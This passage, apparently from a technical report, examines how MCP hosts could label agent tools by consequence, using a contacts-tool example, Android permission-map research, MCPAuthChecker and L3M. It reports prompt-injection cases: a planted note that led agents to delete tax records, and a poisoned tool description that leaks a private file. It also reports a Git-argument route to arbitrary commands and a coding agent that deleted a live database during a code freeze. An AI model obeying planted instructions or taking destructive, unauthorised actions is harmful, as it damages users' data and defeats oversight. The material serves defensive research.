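
### A contacts tool with three functions

Suppose an MCP server offers a tool for managing contacts. The agent supplies an action and a person, and the tool builds the name of a function from the action:

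```python
def contacts(action, person, fields=None):
    handler = getattr(store, action + "_contact")
    return handler(person, fields)
```

Here, store is an address-book library with three functions whose names end in "_contact". It keeps old versions of every contact, so the user can undo an update. Deleting a contact erases the old versions too. A complete table therefore has these entries:

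| Function | Consequence class |
|---|---|
| read_contact | Read-only |
| update_contact | Reversible |
| delete_contact | Irreversible |

The label depends on what the table contains and on how the analysis handles the name that the tool builds.

| Table | Function name | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Resolved to all three functions | Irreversible |
| No entry for delete_contact | Resolved to all three functions | Reversible |
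| Complete | Unresolved, and the analysis ignores the call | Read-only, or none |
| Complete | Unresolved, and the analysis counts every function that fits | Irreversible |

If the table is complete and the analysis finds all three functions, the tool's label correctly reflects the worst it can do. But a host that asks for approval before every use of an irreversible tool would also interrupt the user when the agent uses this one only to look up a phone number.

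A gap in the table changes a tool's label only if it leaves out every call in the tool's most severe class. Without the entry for delete_contact, the label is too mild, and a host that requires review only for irreversible tools would let the agent delete contacts without review. Losing either of the other two entries would not change the label.

The unresolved name is a worse problem. An analysis can trace the action to the agent's request, but that request doesn't exist until someone uses the tool, so C(t) is empty and the formula has no value. If the program treats "found nothing" as "nothing harmful", it labels the tool read-only, even with a complete table. Counting every function that fits the name gives the right answer here. The tool's input schema could also help. If the schema allows only "read", "update" and "delete", and the server enforces it, the analysis can try all three.

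### A missing entry now hides the danger

A check for over-privilege subtracts the permissions an app needs from those it declares. If the map misses a permission the app needs, the check wrongly reports that the developer requested an unnecessary permission. The label formula has no subtraction, so an effect missing from the table is left out of the label.

| Error | Over-privilege check in Android | Consequence label |
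|---|---|---|
| Missing mapping or missed call | A needed permission looks unnecessary | A dangerous tool can look mild |
| False mapping or impossible path | An unnecessary permission looks needed | A mild tool can look dangerous |

With a gap like Stowaway's missing entry for Runtime.exec, a tool that can run any command on the computer could pass as harmless.

These errors are also harder to discover. Felt and colleagues found the gap because they read the code of the apps that Stowaway had flagged. An under-labeled tool isn't flagged, so a researcher also has to check the tools with mild labels. Yao and colleagues needed a full list of the 1,519 tools in 40 repositories to find the 265 destructive tools that their rules had missed.

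They also tested what can happen when a destructive call runs without review. A user asked an agent to list some notes and delete the one titled "old draft". The list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The agents ran on four development kits that don't ask for approval by default. Agents using four inexpensive models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, while those using a fifth model never tried to delete them.

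In a third of the runs, the server correctly marked its delete tool as destructive, but all 180 attempts on that server still succeeded because the kits ignored the hint. Of 41 open-source hosts and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default, and only one, the coding agent Codex CLI, used the destructive hint to decide whether to ask for approval. Even perfect labels would make little difference until more hosts use them.

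### What Android's error rates would mean for tools

Nobody has measured the errors in a consequence table for tools. For illustration, we can assume that it is as faulty as the Android maps. The chance that a call has a false entry would then be 7%, the estimate for PScout's map. The chance that an entry is missing would be 22%, because Arcade's first map lacked 22% of the functions listed by either it or Dynamo.

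If a tool makes ten calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one spurious effect is:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

If the tool has only one severe call, the lookup misses it 22% of the time. With two, the chance of missing both is 0.22², or about 5%.

Suppose also that 21 of every 100 tools are destructive, as in the 40 repositories, and that each destructive tool makes a single severe call. In the worst case, where every spurious effect is severe, about 41 of the 79 harmless tools would get the severe label. The lookup would miss the severe call in four or five destructive tools, but about half of those would still get the severe label because of a spurious effect elsewhere in the tool, leaving two or three under-labeled. If each tool made only one call, about six harmless tools would get the severe label and about five destructive tools would not.

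Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Dawoud and Bugiel found that about 65% of the functions missing from Arcade's map belonged to services its developers had left out entirely. If a consequence table omits a whole library and a tool makes two severe calls through that library, the table misses both calls. The risk of missing both then stays near 22% instead of falling to 5%. False entries can also cluster, in which case fewer than 52% of tools would be labeled with spurious effects.

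### No permission checks to search for

Researchers could derive Android's permission maps because the framework's code contains explicit permission checks. A tool's code has no equivalent check for whether an action is irreversible, so a person or a language model has to judge every entry in the table of consequence labels.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, which studies authorization, or whether a particular caller may use a tool. Android enforces its rules at fixed points in the system, whereas each MCP server's author decides whether to check anything at all and may put the checks in the tool's own function, the code that routes requests, or a helper.

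They built MCPAuthChecker to find servers that let one caller benefit from another's authorization. For example, a server may log in to the messaging service Slack when it starts, then post messages for any program that can reach it. MCPAuthChecker works in several steps:

1. It finds the server's tools, using rules for seven styles of registration.
2. It follows the calls from each tool through the project's functions and looks for authorization checks.
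3. It compares the operations it reaches with a list of sensitive ones, such as running commands or accessing files.
4. If it can't tell whether a check applies to every call, it runs the tool and sees whether the call succeeds.

Huang and colleagues report insecure authorization in 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%). Their breakdown by category covers only 5,400 servers, and the share among those is 53%.

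A missing authorization check doesn't make a tool's effects more serious, and a tool with a proper check can still delete everything. But a consequence lookup also has to find tools and trace their calls, and MCPAuthChecker did both fairly well. In 100 projects that the researchers checked by hand, it found 94% of the Python tools and all of the JavaScript and TypeScript ones. It detected 94% to 96% of the tools' capabilities, with false-positive rates of 8% to 9%. (One figure doesn't fit. They report that 7.4% of the Python tools it listed were false, but their counts and the 94% recall imply about 11%.)

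Yao and colleagues' simpler rules never found 41% of the destructive tools in their audit. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that a better extractor can find many of the tools that simpler rules miss.

The capability results are less useful for labeling consequences. MCPAuthChecker sorts operations into four broad groups: system commands, stored data, network communication, and devices or user interfaces. It puts reading and writing local files in the same group, so a high score doesn't show that it can distinguish a tool that opens a document from one that overwrites it.

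The table would also have to cover far more code than an Android map does. Google maintains one framework, but MCP servers use public libraries by thousands of authors, who can change a function's behavior in any release.

### The same resource can have different outcomes

A permission names a resource, and tools with very different consequences may use the same one:

```python
requests.get(weather_url)
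requests.post(payment_url, json=payment)
```

Both lines need network access, which appears in 83% of AgentBound's manifests for popular servers and so barely distinguishes one server from another. Li and colleagues likewise put open(), read() and write() in a single file category. Two of the servers they examined closely use the network, but one could silently alter tweets and the other could leak the user's search queries.

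A label based on functions instead of resources would separate the two lines above but could still omit what the function acts on. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a live database at the company Replit during a freeze on code changes. The same command would have done little harm on a test copy.

Some effects also come after a command has run. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model decides whether to allow a coding agent's commands, and the model considers anything a command sets up to run at a later installation, build or startup. A lookup would record only that the command wrote to a file. L3M treats this case separately. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, because L3M can restore the old version. But a person has to approve the file's exact contents before the agent can run it, and any further edit cancels the approval.

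### Effects in someone else's system

Android's source code is public, so researchers could follow a call from the app into the system service that handled it. But when a tool orders a book from an online shop, the important effects happen on the shop's computers. The tool's code contains a request to create an order but doesn't show whether the customer has a day to cancel or can't cancel at all. The shop can also change its cancellation policy without any change to the tool.

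A tool's consequences also depend on the account it uses. Huang and colleagues found servers that log in once with powerful credentials for Slack or Amazon's cloud services and use them for every later call. A request to delete a channel may succeed with an administrator's credentials and fail with a guest's. These credentials are often in environment variables on the user's computer, so identical code can have different consequences for different users.

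Android researchers encountered this problem on a small scale when an app opened a web page that asked for the user's location. Such cases were exceptions on Android, but they are normal for tools that connect an agent to an outside service.

### Servers, tools and single calls

An AgentBound manifest covers a whole server, just as an Android manifest covers a whole app. If a server has nine search tools and one delete tool, its manifest includes permission to delete, and a host that relied on the manifest would have to treat all ten tools alike.

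The label L(t) avoids this by covering one tool, and MCPAuthChecker's tracing shows that a program can collect calls tool by tool. A person, however, approves a particular call. The contacts tool needs review when the action is "delete" and probably not when it is "read". The host has the arguments before it sends the call, so the label could depend on them:

L(t, a) = max K(c), for all c that t can call when it receives arguments a

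For the contacts tool, this gives three labels instead of one and removes the needless interruptions. The analysis would have to record which arguments lead to which functions, as Arcade did for Android.

Labeling a tool's consequences from its code is easy when the tool's argument is one of three words and much harder when it is free text. Huang and colleagues describe a server whose tool runs Git with whatever arguments the caller supplies. A caller can change Git's settings so that it starts another program, which lets the tool run any command. An analyst might miss this by assuming that a command beginning with "git" can only affect the project.

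The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have begun to consider labels that change with the call. According to their March post, a new interest group will discuss whether the host should evaluate some annotations at run time, and whether a tool's responses should carry annotations too. Annotated responses would help with combinations of tools, because the host could limit what the agent sends out more strictly after a tool returns text from an outside source.

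### Information in the interface

Tools usually reach outside services through published interfaces, which contain some of the information that a permission lacks. Web requests, for instance, include a method, and by convention GET only retrieves something while DELETE removes it. Library functions can be more specific. The GitHub example in the previous section ends in a function named delete(), and anyone who knows the library can see that it deletes a repository. Someone could write good entries for a popular service once, and they would work for every tool that uses the same library.

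L3M uses this kind of information for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Read-only requests have their own effect class and need no review if the user has limited which clusters the agent may contact. Database commands on Amazon's Redshift service don't have separate classes for reading and writing, so L3M sends them all to review.

The HTTP method and the function's name describe a call's effect on the remote service, but a call can also expose private data. Bühler and colleagues describe a poisoned tool description that tells the agent to fetch a web page and add the contents of a private file to the address. The request is an ordinary GET that changes nothing on the server, but it sends the file's contents there.

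An HTTP POST request is much weaker evidence of a tool's consequences than GET or DELETE, because services use POST for searches as well as payments. The effects of shells, database queries and functions that run code are almost impossible to predict without the arguments. The interface a tool calls is therefore most useful for labeling when the service is well documented and has separate calls for different operations, but the general-purpose functions that can do the most damage are the hardest to label this way.

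### Treating "unknown" as severe

A host can avoid most under-labeling by treating anything unclassified as dangerous. The protocol's defaults already do this for tools without hints, and L3M does it for effect classes that nobody has rated. For example, L3M's class for Amazon cloud credentials has no rating, so L3M treats it as irreversible.

Yao and colleagues estimated the benefits and drawbacks of this policy. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and checked whether a call would run without an approval step under default settings. They then repeated the calculation, assuming every application asked for approval before using any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive.

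| | Current defaults | Ask unless marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive tools that run without approval | 60.7% of pairs | 5.4% |
| Harmless tools for which the user has to approve | 32.5% of pairs | 82.6% |

The second row covers only harmless tools that the researchers' rules had wrongly flagged, often because their names sounded destructive, so the figure may differ for harmless tools in general. The 5.4% is probably too low, since adding the destructive tools that the rules had missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts and kits. The study also records whether a host asks but not whether the person reads the question.

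Under this policy, the host already assumes the worst about a tool with no hints, so a lookup can only make the tool's label milder. A lookup with missing entries can therefore be worse than no lookup. The contacts tool would go to review by default, but a lookup with no entry for delete_contact would take it out of review.

A lookup is safer when it makes a label more severe. The 5.4% that remains consists of destructive tools whose authors marked them as safe. If the lookup finds a delete call in one of them, the host has a reason to overrule the hint, and if it misses the call, the user is no worse off than before. This resembles the search for undeclared permissions in Android apps. Shi and colleagues use the same kind of comparison for tool descriptions. With Ψ_act for a tool's actual side effects and Ψ_claim for those it discloses, they count the description as inconsistent when:

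Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim

They illustrate this with a tool described as "search local files by name" that also lets every user of the computer change the folder. The function that changes a folder's permissions is well known, so even a short table of functions could catch this.

Making a tool's label milder requires a nearly complete list of the calls it makes. In one sample of Android apps, 88% used reflection, which lets code pick functions by name. If agent tools do this nearly as often, a cautious lookup would return "unknown" for many of them and save the user few interruptions.

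L3M tries to reduce the interruptions in another way, by having a second language model check calls that need review. This reviewer has no tools of its own. It reads the call and the agent's reason for it, then approves the call, objects, or suggests a safer way to do the same work. L3M asks a person only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a limited exchange. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer can be wrong, partly because the agent's reason may leave out where a value came from.

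### Enforcing the label

If a host enforces a label, a mistake in the label does less harm. Suppose a lookup labels the contacts tool read-only, and the contacts are in a local file. The host can run the tool's server in a container with read-only access to that file. If the agent tries to delete a contact, the call fails and reveals that the label is wrong, just as a blocked operation reveals an omission in an AgentBound manifest.

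The host can enforce a distinction between two actions only if its controls can detect it. AgentBound's firewall can stop a weather tool from contacting an unknown computer. But it can't distinguish a request for an account balance from a payment when both go to the same bank, so it couldn't stop the redirected cryptocurrency transfer.

The service itself can enforce limits on remote effects. If the user gives the tool read-only credentials, a delete request fails regardless of the tool's code or label. This depends on the service offering such credentials and on people choosing them. GitHub has a read-only mode for its tools, and the protocol's maintainers report that about 17% of users turn it on.

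L3M relies so heavily on enforcement that it lets an agent take some irreversible actions without review. An agent can fetch web pages or send code to another computer without asking, because a person has already listed the permitted destinations. Eisenach and colleagues say this limits the damage but doesn't make every action acceptable. For example, L3M allows someone to give an agent both private source code and access to any website.

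A host can also run the command first and decide afterwards. *Shall We Approve?* describes a system for coding agents that executes a command, records its effects, and keeps the resulting state only if a language model approves. This avoids having to find every call in the code, but like other dynamic analysis, it shows only what the command did in that run. The model is therefore instructed not to treat the absence of network activity as proof of safety. The approach also works only for effects that the system can discard, such as changes to local files, and not for effects such as a payment that has already been sent.
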